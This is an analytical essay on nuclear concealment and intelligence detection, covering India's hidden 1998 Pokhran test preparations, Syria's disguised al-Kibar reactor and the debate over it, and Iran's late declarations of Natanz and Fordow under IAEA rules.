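The netting could have backfired. Nuclear Weapon Archive has a photograph of it covering the mouth of a shaft, and notes that if this was one of three shafts dug in the early 1980s, analysts had probably been able to see the shaft uncovered for almost two decades. Its sudden disappearance would itself have been suspicious.

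It is less clear how far the crews planned their work around the satellites. R.R. Subramanian, a physicist at an Indian defence institute, told Diamond that hiding the preparations only required moving people and materials when the satellites were elsewhere. U.R. Rao, a member of India's Space Commission, agreed that anyone could calculate when the satellites would pass over. But in The Week's *POKHRAN2@20* (1998), he put more weight on secrecy and on doing as little as possible at the site.

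On the last night, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive, the engineers sealed the first shaft at 8.30 pm on 10 May, the second at about 4 am and the third at 7.30 am. Five of the photographic satellite passes listed by Thomson fell between the first sealing and the second. The engineers seem more likely to have relied on the dark than to have stopped work for each pass. Indian newspapers argued that the desert's summer heat also made people and engines harder for infrared cameras to pick out.

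At the time, a State Department spokesman counted 20 recent high-level contacts in which Indian officials had said there were no immediate plans to test. Best (1998), in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report for Congress, writes that when the American ambassador to the United Nations raised the subject in New Delhi on 14 April, Indian leaders replied that they were unlikely to do anything precipitous and were carrying out a full review of security policy. Some of the officials who gave such assurances may have believed them, which could have made their denials more convincing. Jeremiah said there was some evidence that not all of India's leaders knew what was going on, and according to Nuclear Weapon Archive even the defence minister, George Fernandes, did not know.

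A much shakier story, also from 1998, is that India drew American satellites away from Pokhran with activity at Chandipur, a missile range on its east coast. India may have tried this, but there is little sign that it worked. Nine days after the tests, Krishnan and Jose (1998), in *Feint and jab*, reported that heavy equipment had been arriving at Chandipur for a month. The equipment was for a small anti-aircraft missile, the Trishul, but looked like preparations for the Agni, a ballistic missile that interested the Americans far more. Clark treats this as a successful diversion that left Pokhran with little or no satellite coverage. But the story came from the Indian side, and when a reporter put it to Jeremiah, he said he "wouldn't give too much credence" to it. American officials also said at the time that they had been watching Pokhran, and satellites photographed activity there on 8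 May and again on the day of the tests.

Two popular details, the crews' radio code words and the scientists' disguises, have the weakest support. Clark's source for the code words is an Indian article from 2018, the year a Hindi film dramatised the tests. Nuclear Weapon Archive had listed "White House" and "Taj Mahal" as names for two of the shafts by 2001, but it did not say that crews used them to mislead eavesdroppers. Clark also writes, without giving a source, that scientists travelled to Pokhran in small groups under false names, pretending to attend conferences, and wore army fatigues at the site to look like maintenance troops. The disguise would have been a sensible precaution, since a satellite photograph could show how many people were there and perhaps the colour of their clothes, but not their faces.

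### Whether Washington was looking

American officials first blamed Indian concealment. "We had zero warning," one told Gertz, in *India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise*, published the day after the tests. The Indian nuclear researcher G. Balachandran agreed, telling Diamond it was a matter of "their intelligence being good, our deception being better".

This explanation soon became harder to defend. According to CBS News' *How Did CIA Miss Nuclear Blasts?*, The Washington Post had learned that a satellite picked up clear evidence of preparations at midnight on Sunday, Washington time, six hours before the explosions. None of the analysts tracking India's nuclear programme was on duty, because nothing unusual had appeared earlier, so they only saw the pictures when they came to work on Monday.

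Rediff's *Why the CIA failed to detect plans for Pokhran* (1998) summarises a later, more detailed reconstruction by the Post. In this account, a satellite recorded bulldozers near the site on 8 May. Shortly after 3 a.m. on 11 May, an analyst saw a picture of fences being removed, but experienced officers did not arrive to review it for nearly five hours. This account and the earlier one disagree about whether anyone saw the crucial picture before the explosions, which came at 6.14 a.m. in Washington. If the later account is right, an analyst had about three hours to raise the alarm.

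Thomson's table fits the report of a midnight picture. USA 129 came into view of Pokhran at 9.55 a.m. Indian time, which was 12.25 a.m. in Washington. If the Indians had fired at about 9 a.m. as planned, the satellite would have arrived almost an hour too late to give warning. They fired nearly seven hours late, and five photographic passes took place while the site was ready for the test.

Strobe Talbott, deputy secretary of state at the time of the tests, describes how senior US officials learned of them in Brookings' *The Lost Half Century* (2004). The head of the State Department's intelligence bureau heard from her deputy, who had heard from CNN. Talbott then telephoned the deputy director of central intelligence for details, but the deputy director had not yet heard about the tests. The secretary of state and the national security adviser had also learned of them from CNN.

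Tenet commissioned Jeremiah's review with a ten-day deadline. It remains classified, but Jeremiah described its findings on 2 June. He blamed intelligence analysts' and policymakers' assumption that "everybody else is going to work like we work". Washington expected the BJP to drop its election promise on nuclear weapons, because Western politicians often drop such promises once in office and a test would bring economic sanctions. Kay's inspectors had made a similar mistake when they judged Iraqi sites by American standards.

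The BJP had shown signs that it was serious about testing. Vajpayee had briefly been prime minister in 1996 and had ordered preparations for a test before his government fell. That August he asked Wisner, "What if we start underground tests?", and the embassy reported that he seemed to favour them, according to the documents Burr published. But nuclear specialists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory thought India's scientists would resist testing because the scientists knew their devices might not work. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, found that the CIA, in a paper of 13 April 1998 on the new government, hardly mentioned nuclear weapons and expected no imminent change in policy.

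Jeremiah also found that too few people were assigned to look at the pictures. One analyst regularly did the task. The satellites took far more pictures than anyone could examine, leaving "an awful lot of stuff on the cutting room floor". Countries that Washington regarded as rogue states and places where American troops were deployed had priority for satellites and staff. Best says that the agencies checked Pokhran on a "regular, but not constant, basis". According to Geospatial World's *Pokharan ’98*, a compilation of press reports of uneven quality, satellites photographed the site only once every 6 to 24 hours. If that is roughly right, most of the 13 to 15 daily passes produced no picture of it.

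For the review, ten analysts and three support staff spent about five days re-examining everything. They knew by then that India had tested, yet Jeremiah said only that they could piece together things that might have suggested a test. Much of the activity had been going on since the early 1990s, so the question was whether the last few days looked different. The difficulty of finding clear signs even in hindsight suggests that the Indian engineers hid their preparations well. Jeremiah called the blame "about equal" between American failure and Indian secrecy, and described India's actions as effective denial.

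Pakistan's tests two weeks later support the view that attention made a large difference. By the end of the week of the Indian tests, American satellites had detected equipment arriving at a site in Baluchistan. On 27 May officials reported that the Pakistanis were pouring cement into a shaft and predicted a test within hours. Pakistan tested the next day. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the analysts watching India, because Pakistan's foreign minister had been telling reporters that a test was certain. But it shows that satellites could detect test preparations when enough people were looking for them.

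The agencies had also failed to predict India's first test, in 1974. Richelson calls the official explanations for the two failures "strikingly similar". The earlier one cited the low priority given to India and poor communication between agencies. A follow-up memo in January 1975 recommended making sure that interpreters examined the images analysts had asked for.

If analysts had read the midnight picture at once, Washington would have had just under six hours' warning. Jeremiah doubted that any amount of warning would have stopped the tests, since the BJP was determined to go ahead. Rao's government had been undecided in 1995 and was much easier to dissuade.

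### What the seismic stations recorded

Unlike satellites, which can give warning of a test, seismic stations can only record one after it has happened. On 11 May 1998, stations outside India registered a single event at 10:13:44 UTC, or 3.43 p.m. in India. Nuclear Weapon Archive gives its magnitude as 5.0, plus or minus 0.4. The US Geological Survey's figure was 5.2, according to Bharat Rakshak Monitor (2001). The calculated position was 2.8 kilometres from the site of the 1974 test.

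India fired three devices at the same moment, in shafts about a kilometre apart, so outsiders could estimate only their combined power. India claimed a total of about 55 kilotons, equal to 55,000 tonnes of TNT, but some Western scientists estimated 10 to 15 kilotons.

On 13 May India announced two more explosions, of 0.5 and 0.3 kilotons. No station outside the country recorded them. The global monitoring network was designed to detect explosions above 1 kiloton, so it might have missed ones this small. But Nuclear Weapon Archive considers the complete lack of a signal inexplicable if India's figures are even roughly right, and suggests that each explosion may have been below 0.1 kilotons. If India had not announced these tests, nobody would have had reason to suspect them from the seismic record.

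### How often satellites pass in 2026

The gaps in Thomson's table have since become much shorter. *War is getting harder to hide from space* (Scientific American, June 2026) reports that Planet, an American company, photographs much of the Earth every day with about 200 satellites. Its competitor Vantor has only 10, but they take much sharper pictures, can return to a high-priority place 15 times a day, and can deliver an image in as little as 15 minutes. Princeton researcher Igor Morić calculates that all the commercial satellites together could photograph every place on Earth every few hours.

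Radar images are also more widely available now. Thomson's list included two American radar satellites, and today companies such as Finland's ICEYE sell radar images to governments and private customers. A radar image taken at two in the morning would show a bulldozer out of place, even if it was put back by dawn and a daily photograph missed the change. Another company, HawkEye 360, uses 30 satellites to locate radio transmitters and can check most places about once an hour. Such satellites could locate a radio even if code words hid the meaning of its messages.

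Governments have also expanded their own fleets. The US National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, began launching a large constellation of smaller ones in 2024. It does not publish how often they pass over a given place, so outsiders can no longer assume that a table of known satellites includes most of those overhead.

However, Vantor's 15 visits a day are for places that a customer has already marked as important, which Pokhran was not in the spring of 1998. Commercial operators can also hold images back. During the 2026 war with Iran, Planet announced it would delay releasing images of parts of the Middle East by 14 days, whereas the engineers at Pokhran sealed all three shafts in one night.

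## Syria's disguised reactor at al-Kibar

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a large square building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. Satellites had photographed the building for years, but Syria had hidden its purpose. American officials said it was a nearly finished nuclear reactor for making plutonium, while the Syrian government said it was a military building with no nuclear function. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that it was "very likely" a reactor and confirmed this in September 2026, after a new Syrian government allowed excavation.

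In the meantime, much of the argument was about features missing from the pictures. The site had no cooling tower, tall stack, power lines or fence, so either Syria had disguised a reactor very well or there was no reactor.

### The North Korean model

According to American officials, Syria had modelled the building on North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Both were gas-graphite reactors, a type that only North Korea had built in the previous 35 years. The core is a large pile of graphite with channels that hold rods of natural uranium metal. Carbon dioxide flows through the channels and carries the heat to heat exchangers, where water absorbs it.

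Al-Kibar lacked two parts of this system that are easy to see from above at Yongbyon. *Syria's Short Stack* (Acton, 2008) describes them as a tall, thin stack attached to the reactor building, for venting carbon dioxide, and a shorter, much thicker cooling tower to the south, for the water.

Seven weeks after the strike, Albright and Brannan (2007), in *Suspect Reactor Construction Site in Eastern Syria*, identified the building in a commercial satellite image. It was about 47 metres on each side, roughly the same as the reactor building at Yongbyon, and stood 780 metres from the river. They estimated from its size that the reactor would have produced 20 to 25 megawatts of heat and about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year.

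The arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis suspected that al-Kibar was smaller than the Yongbyon reactor. In Arms Control Wonk's *Just How Big Was Al Kibar Again?* (2008), he counted just over 50 fuel channels in a photograph of the Syrian reactor, against 97 at Yongbyon. He cubed this ratio to compare the volumes of the two cores, and concluded that al-Kibar could make only about 1 kilogram of plutonium a year. But the channels are spread across the top of the core, so their number already reflects two of its three dimensions. With that corrected, and assuming the same spacing between channels, al-Kibar would have had about two-fifths of Yongbyon's capacity and made 2 to 3 kilograms a year.

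Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, maintained that the reactors at al-Kibar and Yongbyon were similar in size (Lewis, *Hayden Sticks to Al Kibar Size Estimate*). The fuel that inspectors found in Syria in 2026 supports his estimate. It included 55 tonnes of fuel rods, and Yongbyon's core holds about 50 tonnes (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). However, Syria could have made spare fuel for a smaller core.

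### How Syria hid each part

The reactor hall at Yongbyon rises above the lower parts of its building, giving it a stepped outline. The Syrians built a similar shape and disguised it. According to the transcript of the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), they finished the main hall, then added thin curtain walls and a light false roof that made the building look like a plain box. This misled even people who were looking for a reactor. Albright and Brannan noticed a faint square on the roof, close in size to the raised part of Yongbyon's, and thought the Syrians might be about to build an upper storey there, when by the officials' account the hall was already under the false roof.

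The North Korean design made it easier to hide the interior early in construction. Builders assemble the reactor vessel in place, piece by piece, so the building does not have to stay open for a crane to lower in a finished vessel. The oldest high-quality satellite image that American analysts could find already showed a building complete on the outside.

The building still looked too low to hold a reactor of Yongbyon's size. Albright and Brannan explained why in a second report in May 2008, after American officials had briefed them. According to the summary in *Extensive Camouflage Dupes Experts* (2008), the building stood over underground chambers tens of metres deep, with room for the reactor, a reserve water tank and pools for spent fuel.

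The same report also addressed the missing stack. Air could enter through louvres at the top of two structures against one wall, out of satellites' view. The false roof may have covered the base of a stack, and American experts thought the Syrians could have pushed a pipe or small stack through the roof once the reactor was running. That part of the disguise might have lasted only until the reactor started. Acton had been telling people that a reactor without a stack could not be close to completion, and he admitted he had been wrong. He also felt sorry for the workers, because a small stack would release slightly radioactive gas closer to the ground than the usual tall one.

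The Syrians planned to cool the reactor with river water instead of building a cooling tower. Pipes ran up a canyon from a pump house on the Euphrates to an underground tank at the reactor site. Pumps would have sent water from the tank through the heat exchangers, and a separate pipe would have returned the hot water to the river. Lewis cited calculations that the Euphrates could have cooled even a reactor as large as Yongbyon's without unreasonable pumping.

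The electric cables apparently ran in trenches. This was easier than at Tarmiya, because a reactor needs far less electricity than a calutron plant, mainly for pumps and gas blowers. The site also had no lines to carry power away, which American officials took as evidence that the Syrians wanted the reactor for plutonium rather than electricity.

The canyon hid the building from people on nearby roads, and a mound of earth blocked the view from the canyon floor. The site had no fence and no anti-aircraft missiles nearby. Oleson (2019), in *The Destruction of Al-Kibar*, regards their absence as part of the deception, along with the rubble and wandering animals around the site. Iraq had also left Tarmiya without a fence, but Tarmiya lay inside a closed military zone, while a public highway passed 25 metres from al-Kibar's pump house. Oleson also repeats a claim that the Syrians made the reactor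 look like an old Ottoman fort, but the American officials, who called the building "non-descript", mentioned no such likeness.

Syria also limited what its own staff knew. A former director at the state's Scientific Studies and Research Centre said that staff went to the facility for specific technical jobs and learned nothing outside their own fields, according to Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026). Mohammed Suleiman, the general said to have run the project, reportedly sent sensitive messages by motorcycle in sealed envelopes because he expected Israel to intercept electronic ones.

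### How American analysts identified it

American intelligence agencies identified the reactor about six years after their first suspicions, officials told reporters on 24 April 2008. In 2001 the agencies learned of contacts between North Korean nuclear organisations and senior Syrian officials. They reviewed older intelligence and concluded that the contacts had probably begun as early as 1997. By 2003 they thought the cooperation was probably nuclear, because of who was involved, but they did not know what the two countries were doing or where.

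In 2005 the intelligence agencies received indications of a joint project in the Dayr az Zawr region of eastern Syria. Analysts searched satellite images and found a large building under construction near the Euphrates. One government expert called it "odd and in the middle of nowhere", and the agencies labelled it an "enigma facility", according to a passage from the May 2008 report reproduced in *Sommartorpet, den syriska upplagan* (Gudmundson, 2008). The analysts could see no large electrical supply, ventilation or cooling system, so they had no grounds for calling it a reactor.

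Oleson gives another version, from the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, in which the search began after the US National Security Agency noticed a suspicious number of telephone calls between North Korea and al-Kibar in the spring of 2004. If the agency had traced the calls to al-Kibar itself, it is hard to see why analysts had to search a whole region for the site a year later.

In the spring of 2007 the United States obtained dozens of ground-level photographs of the building, inside and out, at different stages of construction. The officials would not say who had supplied them. Oleson writes that Israeli agents had copied almost three dozen from the computer of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, while he was in Vienna for an IAEA meeting that March.

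The photographs showed parts of the reactor that the roof now hid. One showed the steel liner for the reactor vessel before installation, covered in small water pipes to protect the surrounding concrete from heat. Another showed the top of the vessel before workers poured concrete around the vertical tubes for fuel and control rods. The tubes were arranged similarly to those at Yongbyon.

Analysts still had to establish that the photographs came from this building. They compared the windows, doors and holes in the walls with those in the satellite images. One series of photographs also led from a crawlspace near the reactor to a ventilation duct that came out of a window, and analysts could find the same window and duct in the satellite images.

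The analysts also considered other uses for the building. An oil-fired power station would have needed fuel storage and turbines, and an irrigation or water treatment works would have needed pipes leading away from the site. Oleson reports that a "red team", a group assigned to challenge the other analysts' conclusions, finally said, "If it's not a nuclear reactor, then it's a fake nuclear reactor."

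The officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor. At the time of the strike, they had medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build it, and this rose afterwards. They believed the plutonium was for weapons because they could think of no other use for it. But they had only low confidence in this, because they had found no reprocessing plant nearby and no sign of work on a bomb.

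Hayden later said, in a speech reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008), that his analysts would soon have identified the reactor even without the photographs. Once the Syrians laid pipes for a massive cooling system out to the Euphrates in the spring of 2007, he said, there would have been "little doubt". The pipes were important evidence. Albright and Brannan thought an earlier Google Earth image, taken before the pump station existed, would have been very difficult to interpret.

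But Hayden was probably too confident. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said his experts had carefully analysed satellite imagery and thought it unlikely that the building was a nuclear facility. By then, anyone could see the image Albright and Brannan had published, which showed the pump station. Hayden's analysts also knew about the North Korean contacts, which would have made them more likely to see a reactor. Even if he was right, the pipes appeared late. The Syrians finished the outside of the pipeline and pump house in early August 2007, and American officials thought the reactor could have started at any time after that, though weeks or months of testing were likely.

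### The sceptics' case

Several people who doubted the American account were well qualified to judge it. They included Robert Kelley, a former senior IAEA inspector; Scott Ritter, a former UN weapons inspector; and Yousry Abushady, who had been the IAEA's leading specialist on North Korean reactors. An opinion piece, *What Did Israel Bomb in the Syrian Desert in 2007?* (Snider, 2018), gathered their arguments.

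Their simplest objection was that nobody would leave such a valuable site unguarded. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) described the reactor as "carefully hidden from view". Syria's ambassador in Washington, Imad Moustapha, answered that commercial satellites had been photographing the supposedly secret site for five or six years and that it had no checkpoint, barbed wire, air defences or electricity. Kelley added that the images showed no buses and only a few motorcycles, which suggested very few workers for a reactor about to start.

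Abushady based his argument on the site's design. He put the building at little more than a third of the height of the Yongbyon reactor. He also said that a North Korean reactor needed at least 20 supporting buildings, and that al-Kibar had few or none. Every gas-graphite reactor he knew of had a separate building for its spent fuel pond, and he could not find one at al-Kibar.

Ritter objected that nothing connected the photographs of a reactor's interior to those of the building's exterior. The officials had described the connection in some detail but released only a few of the dozens of pictures, so outsiders had to trust their description.

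Kelley made the most detailed criticism of the water supply, in *Water supply to the Syrian bombed site* (2015). The pump house on the river stood about 60 metres below the reactor, and he could see no reservoir between them. He argued that a power failure would stop cooling immediately and might melt the core. The route also had no treatment plant, so the pumps would have sent silt and debris into the heat exchangers.

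He thought the main supply came from a large water treatment plant in the desert nearby, which had settling ponds, filters and its own five-kilometre pipeline from the Euphrates. The plant was about 50 metres higher than the reactor, so its water could have kept flowing downhill during a power cut. In images from 2004, Kelley could already see the trace of a pipeline from the plant to al-Kibar. American officials had said Syria started preparing such a connection only after the strike, probably as part of the cover-up. The IAEA had marked the link on a plan as a narrow pipe for treated water, an electrical connection, or both.

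Kelley's argument about water therefore did not rule out a reactor, and he acknowledged that the building might have been one. He mainly thought the IAEA had misunderstood how the site worked and missed a useful signature. He searched satellite images of Syria's rivers and cities for a similar plant and found one near a salt mine at Tibni, which he suggested could be hiding debris from al-Kibar or another secret facility. The IAEA told him in 2010 that it was not convinced. Looking for similar plants was sensible even if this suspicion was wrong, because builders often reuse designs, as Iraq did at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat.

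His other objections concerned materials. Ritter estimated that the core would have contained about 325 tons of graphite in some 30,000 bricks, and both men expected an air strike to scatter it widely. IAEA inspectors found very little graphite, and they found no barite in the concrete. Barite is a dense mineral that can be added to concrete to block more radiation. Syria had bought large quantities of it, and the IAEA had suggested that some could have been for the reactor.

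The sceptics overstated parts of this case. Kelley wrote that American intelligence had low confidence that the building was a reactor, but the low confidence was about its use for weapons. He also wrote that the graphite particles were not pure enough for a reactor, although his footnote quotes the IAEA's finding that they were too small to test for purity. Abushady reportedly said that the samples contained no graphite, which contradicts the same finding.

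### What the 2026 findings answer

The 2026 confirmation that Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar rests on excavation, nuclear material and information from Syria's new government. At al-Kibar, inspectors saw newly uncovered cooling infrastructure "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*, 2026). At another site, they had to tear down walls to reach about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal (ABC News, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, 2026). Most of it was in finished fuel rods. The rest was scrap and waste (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*).

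The fuel is particularly strong evidence because rods of natural uranium metal suit a gas-graphite reactor, and Syria's known research reactor, a 30-kilowatt machine from China, could not have used them. The findings bear on the sceptics' objections as follows.

| Objection | After September 2026 |
|---|---|
| No cooling tower | Answered: excavation uncovered a cooling system suited to a reactor |
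| No fence, guards or air defences | Answered: Syria built a reactor without them |
| No fuel plant or other support nearby | Largely answered: Syria made and stored fuel at other sites, and planned reprocessing work elsewhere |
| No tall stack or visible power lines | Answered indirectly: a reactor was there, but press accounts of the findings do not describe its ventilation or wiring |
| Building too low | Answered indirectly: the same accounts give no depth for the underground part |
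| River pump house unsuitable as the main water supply | Open: the cooling system existed, but its main source of water remains unclear |
| Too little graphite, and no barite | Open |

The missing barite is the weaker of the last two objections, because a thicker wall of ordinary concrete can also block radiation. The missing graphite is harder to explain. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in September 2026 that the reactor was almost complete, with only the fuel left to load, according to The Brussels Times' *Nuclear reactor found in Syria was likely used to produce weapons* (2026). If that is right, hundreds of tons of graphite should have been in place when the bombs fell. The thick concrete vessel may have kept most of it together until Syrian crews removed it and then demolished the ruins, but this is a guess.

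The findings also leave some of the American conclusions unproven. Grossi said the reactor was very efficient at making material for weapons but that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged", The Jerusalem Post reported. The IAEA's published conclusions do not establish how much North Korea contributed to the design and construction. Lewis wondered in 2008 whether the Syrians might have done more of the work themselves than Washington assumed.

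### How much a missing sign should count

An analyst who looks for a cooling tower, a stack and power lines and finds none of them should think a reactor less likely. How much less depends on how often a real reactor would show none of these signs. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

P(reactor | no signs) = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

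where p is the probability before looking, a is the share of reactors that would show no signs, and b is the share of other buildings that would show none. All the numbers that follow are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose the analyst starts with a 20% probability that the building is a reactor, and that other buildings never show these signs, so b is 1. Among 1,000 such buildings, 200 would be reactors. If only 5% of reactors show no signs, 10 of the 810 buildings without signs would be reactors, and the probability would fall to about 1%. If 60% of reactors show none, 120 of the 920 buildings without signs would be reactors, and the probability would fall only to about 13%.

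Sceptics pointed to a long list of missing features, but these absences should not be treated as independent, because a government that decides to hide a reactor can remove the tower, the stack, the power lines and the fence together. If each of these four signs had an even chance of being absent, independently of the others, only about 6% of reactors would lack all four. Among reactors that a government has decided to hide, the share could be closer to 60%. Missing signs lower the probability that a building is a reactor in both cases, but they lower it less when the government is good at hiding things.

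How convincing the photographs seem also depends on how likely a reactor seemed beforehand. Suppose the photographs were 50 times as likely to turn up if the building was a reactor than if it was not, allowing for the chance that somebody had faked or mislabelled them. They would raise a probability of 13% to about 88%, but one of 1.2% to only about 38%. Two people could therefore trust the photographs equally and still disagree about the building. Many people in 2008 trusted them less than this example assumes. Syria's government disputed the American account by pointing to Washington's claims about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion, according to NTI's *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)*.

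## Iran's late declarations of Natanz and Fordow

Iran declared its two best-known enrichment plants late, whereas Syria's former government never declared al-Kibar. Iran told the IAEA about Natanz six months after an opposition group had exposed it, and about Fordow four days before three Western leaders exposed it. Whether Iran broke its agreements by waiting depends largely on Code 3.1, the rule on when a state must report a new nuclear plant.

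### What the two versions of Code 3.1 require

Iran's safeguards agreement, in force since May 1974, requires it to give the IAEA design information on a new facility "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced". Design information describes a plant's purpose, layout and capacity so inspectors can plan their checks. The agreement leaves the exact deadline to Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements, a more technical document that the state and the IAEA agree on.

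The 1976 wording required Iran to report a plant, normally at least 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive there for the first time. Material arrives near the end of a project, so a state could choose a site, construct the building and install the machines without telling anyone. If the work took five years, the state could legally keep the plant secret for the first four and a half. The state also set its own schedule, so any delay to the plant postponed the deadline. A government that finished a plant and left it empty as a reserve would never have reached the deadline.

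Under the modified wording, which the IAEA's board requested in 1992, a state can still deliberate in secret, but it must declare a new facility as soon as it decides to build it or to authorise construction, whichever comes first. It must then supply more detail as the design and construction proceed.

The change matters most when an enrichment plant is discovered during construction. Under the 1976 wording, the government can say it was going to report the plant later, and nobody can prove otherwise, whereas under the modified wording it is already in breach. Inspectors may still struggle to establish how long it has been in breach, because the obligation to report starts when the government decides to build, and satellite images can only show when digging began.

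Neither version covers places that handle no nuclear material. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) notes that Iran did not have to declare a workshop that made centrifuge parts or a plant that produced heavy water.

### Natanz, 2002 to 2003

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The following month ElBaradei, the IAEA's head, asked Iran's vice president, Gholamreza Aghazadeh, whether this was true. According to the IAEA, Aghazadeh gave "some information" about Iran's plans and agreed to a visit. The visit was planned for October but did not take place until 21 and 22 February 2003.

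During the visit, Iran declared two enrichment plants at Natanz. One was a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges, with more than 100 casings already in place. The other was an underground plant designed for more than 50,000 centrifuges. Iran also agreed to the modified Code 3.1 and confirmed this in a letter of 26 February. The 1976 wording had applied until that day.

Building Natanz in secret was therefore mostly legal. Iran planned to start installing centrifuges in the large plant in early 2005, so under the 1976 wording it did not have to report the plant until July 2004, almost two years after the opposition group exposed it. The case of the pilot plant is less clear. Iran expected to begin testing single machines there in June 2003. If those tests were to use uranium, the 180-day deadline fell in December 2002, and Iran missed it by about two months. The IAEA did not pursue the point,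 and did not include the construction of Natanz when it listed Iran's failures in June 2003.

The failures it did list mostly concerned 1.8 tonnes of uranium compounds that Iran had imported in 1991 and never reported. Iran argued that it had not needed to report them because they came to less than one "effective kilogram", an accounting unit in which a tonne of natural uranium counts as a tenth of a kilogram. The IAEA replied that Iran had misread its agreement, which required advance notice of imports above that threshold but also required Iran to report smaller ones.

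Kerr reported in *IAEA Presses Iran to Comply With Nuclear Safeguards* that the IAEA's board expressed "concern" about these failures on 19 June 2003 but did not call them a violation.

### Iran returns to the old wording

Iran applied the modified code for four years. By early 2007 its case was before the UN Security Council, which tightened sanctions on 24 March by adopting resolution 1747. The Iranian cabinet met the next day. A government spokesman, quoted in Iran Watch's *Elham* (2007), said that Iran would halt part of its cooperation with the IAEA until the Security Council handed the case back. The spokesman cited a December 2006 law that required the government to review this cooperation. Another Iranian news report, reproduced in Iran Watch's *IAEO* (2007), described the decision to stop reporting new plants at an early stage as a reaction to the resolution.

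Iran gave the IAEA a more legal explanation. On 29 March it wrote that the modified code, which it had accepted in 2003, was "not yet ratified by the parliament", and that it had "suspended" the code and would "revert" to the 1976 version. The IAEA asked Iran the next day to reconsider, according to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007).

Iran had applied the rule since 2003 without ratifying it, which suggests that the resolution was the main reason, although both explanations may be sincere.

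The first site affected was the heavy-water reactor that Iran was building at Arak, which was already publicly known. Iran had given the IAEA design information on the reactor, but now argued that inspectors had no reason to check this information so early, because the reactor was "far beyond receiving nuclear material". By 13 April 2007 Iran was refusing them access, and the IAEA had to follow the construction on satellite images.

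In December 2007 the IAEA also asked for information on a power station that Iran had publicly announced for Darkhovin, in the south-west, and waited almost two years for an answer.

### The Fordow letter

On 21 September 2009 Iran wrote to the IAEA that it "has decided to construct a new pilot fuel enrichment plant". The wording made the decision sound recent, although Iran added that the plant was already under construction. On 25 September President Barack Obama, Prime Minister Gordon Brown and President Nicolas Sarkozy jointly announced in Pittsburgh that Iran had been building a secret enrichment plant near the city of Qom. They called for an immediate inspection, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009).

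Inspectors reached the plant, called Fordow, on 26 October. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) describes it as at an advanced stage of construction, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges but none yet installed. Iran said that no nuclear material had entered the plant and that it would start operating in 2011.

Iran said it wanted Fordow as a reserve plant because other countries were threatening to attack Natanz. It said its atomic energy organisation received the site in the second half of 2007 and then started building.

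This date suited Iran's legal case because it fell after Iran had suspended the modified code, but the IAEA had evidence that pointed to an earlier one. Commercial satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. Several governments also told the agency that design work had begun in 2006, when Iran was still applying the modified code. If Iran decided to build the plant that year, its suspension of the code in 2007 came too late to excuse its failure to declare the plant. The images alone could not show when Iran made that decision, because Iran said it had prepared the site as one of several emergency centres for different organisations. The IAEA therefore asked to speak to the project manager and the designers, and to see their original drawings.

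The table compares the deadlines for four plants. The dates in the third column are 180 days before Iran's planned starting dates, on the assumption that nuclear material would first arrive at about the planned start.

| Plant | Planned start | Report due under the 1976 wording | What is known about the decision to build | When Iran reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, pilot plant | June 2003 | December 2002 | Taken before August 2002 | 21–22 February 2003 |
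| Natanz, large plant | 2005 or later | July 2004 or later | Taken before August 2002 | 21–22 February 2003 |
| Fordow | 2011 | Between July 2010 and July 2011 | Second half of 2007, by Iran's account; other governments dated the design work to 2006 | 21 September 2009 |
| Darkhovin power station | 2015 | 2014 or 2015 | Announced by December 2007 | 22 September 2009 |

Iran reported Fordow at least nine months earlier than the 1976 wording required. Under the modified wording, the report was about two years late, even if Iran's own dates were right.

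Iran sent the Darkhovin information the day after the Fordow letter. In both cases it said it was acting from a desire to cooperate, not a legal duty. It also assured the IAEA that it had no other undeclared facilities under construction or in operation, and that it would report future ones "according to Iran's obligations". The two sides disagreed about what those obligations were, so the promise gave the IAEA little assurance. In November the IAEA asked Iran to confirm that it had not decided to build any other plants, because the modified code required states to report a plant once they decided to build it.

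### The legal dispute

The IAEA bases its case on Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement. The agency argues that because it and Iran agreed the Subsidiary Arrangements together, they can only change them together, and that nothing in the safeguards agreement lets one side suspend a provision. It treated the modified code as binding from the date of Iran's 2003 letter accepting it.

Iran argues that its parliament never ratified the change, so the government was free to return to the earlier rule. Under treaty law, a state cannot usually escape an international commitment by pointing to its own domestic procedures, unless making the commitment broke a fundamental domestic rule and the other side should have noticed. Iran also told the IAEA in 2007 that it was "suspending" the modified code, which suggests that the code had been in effect.

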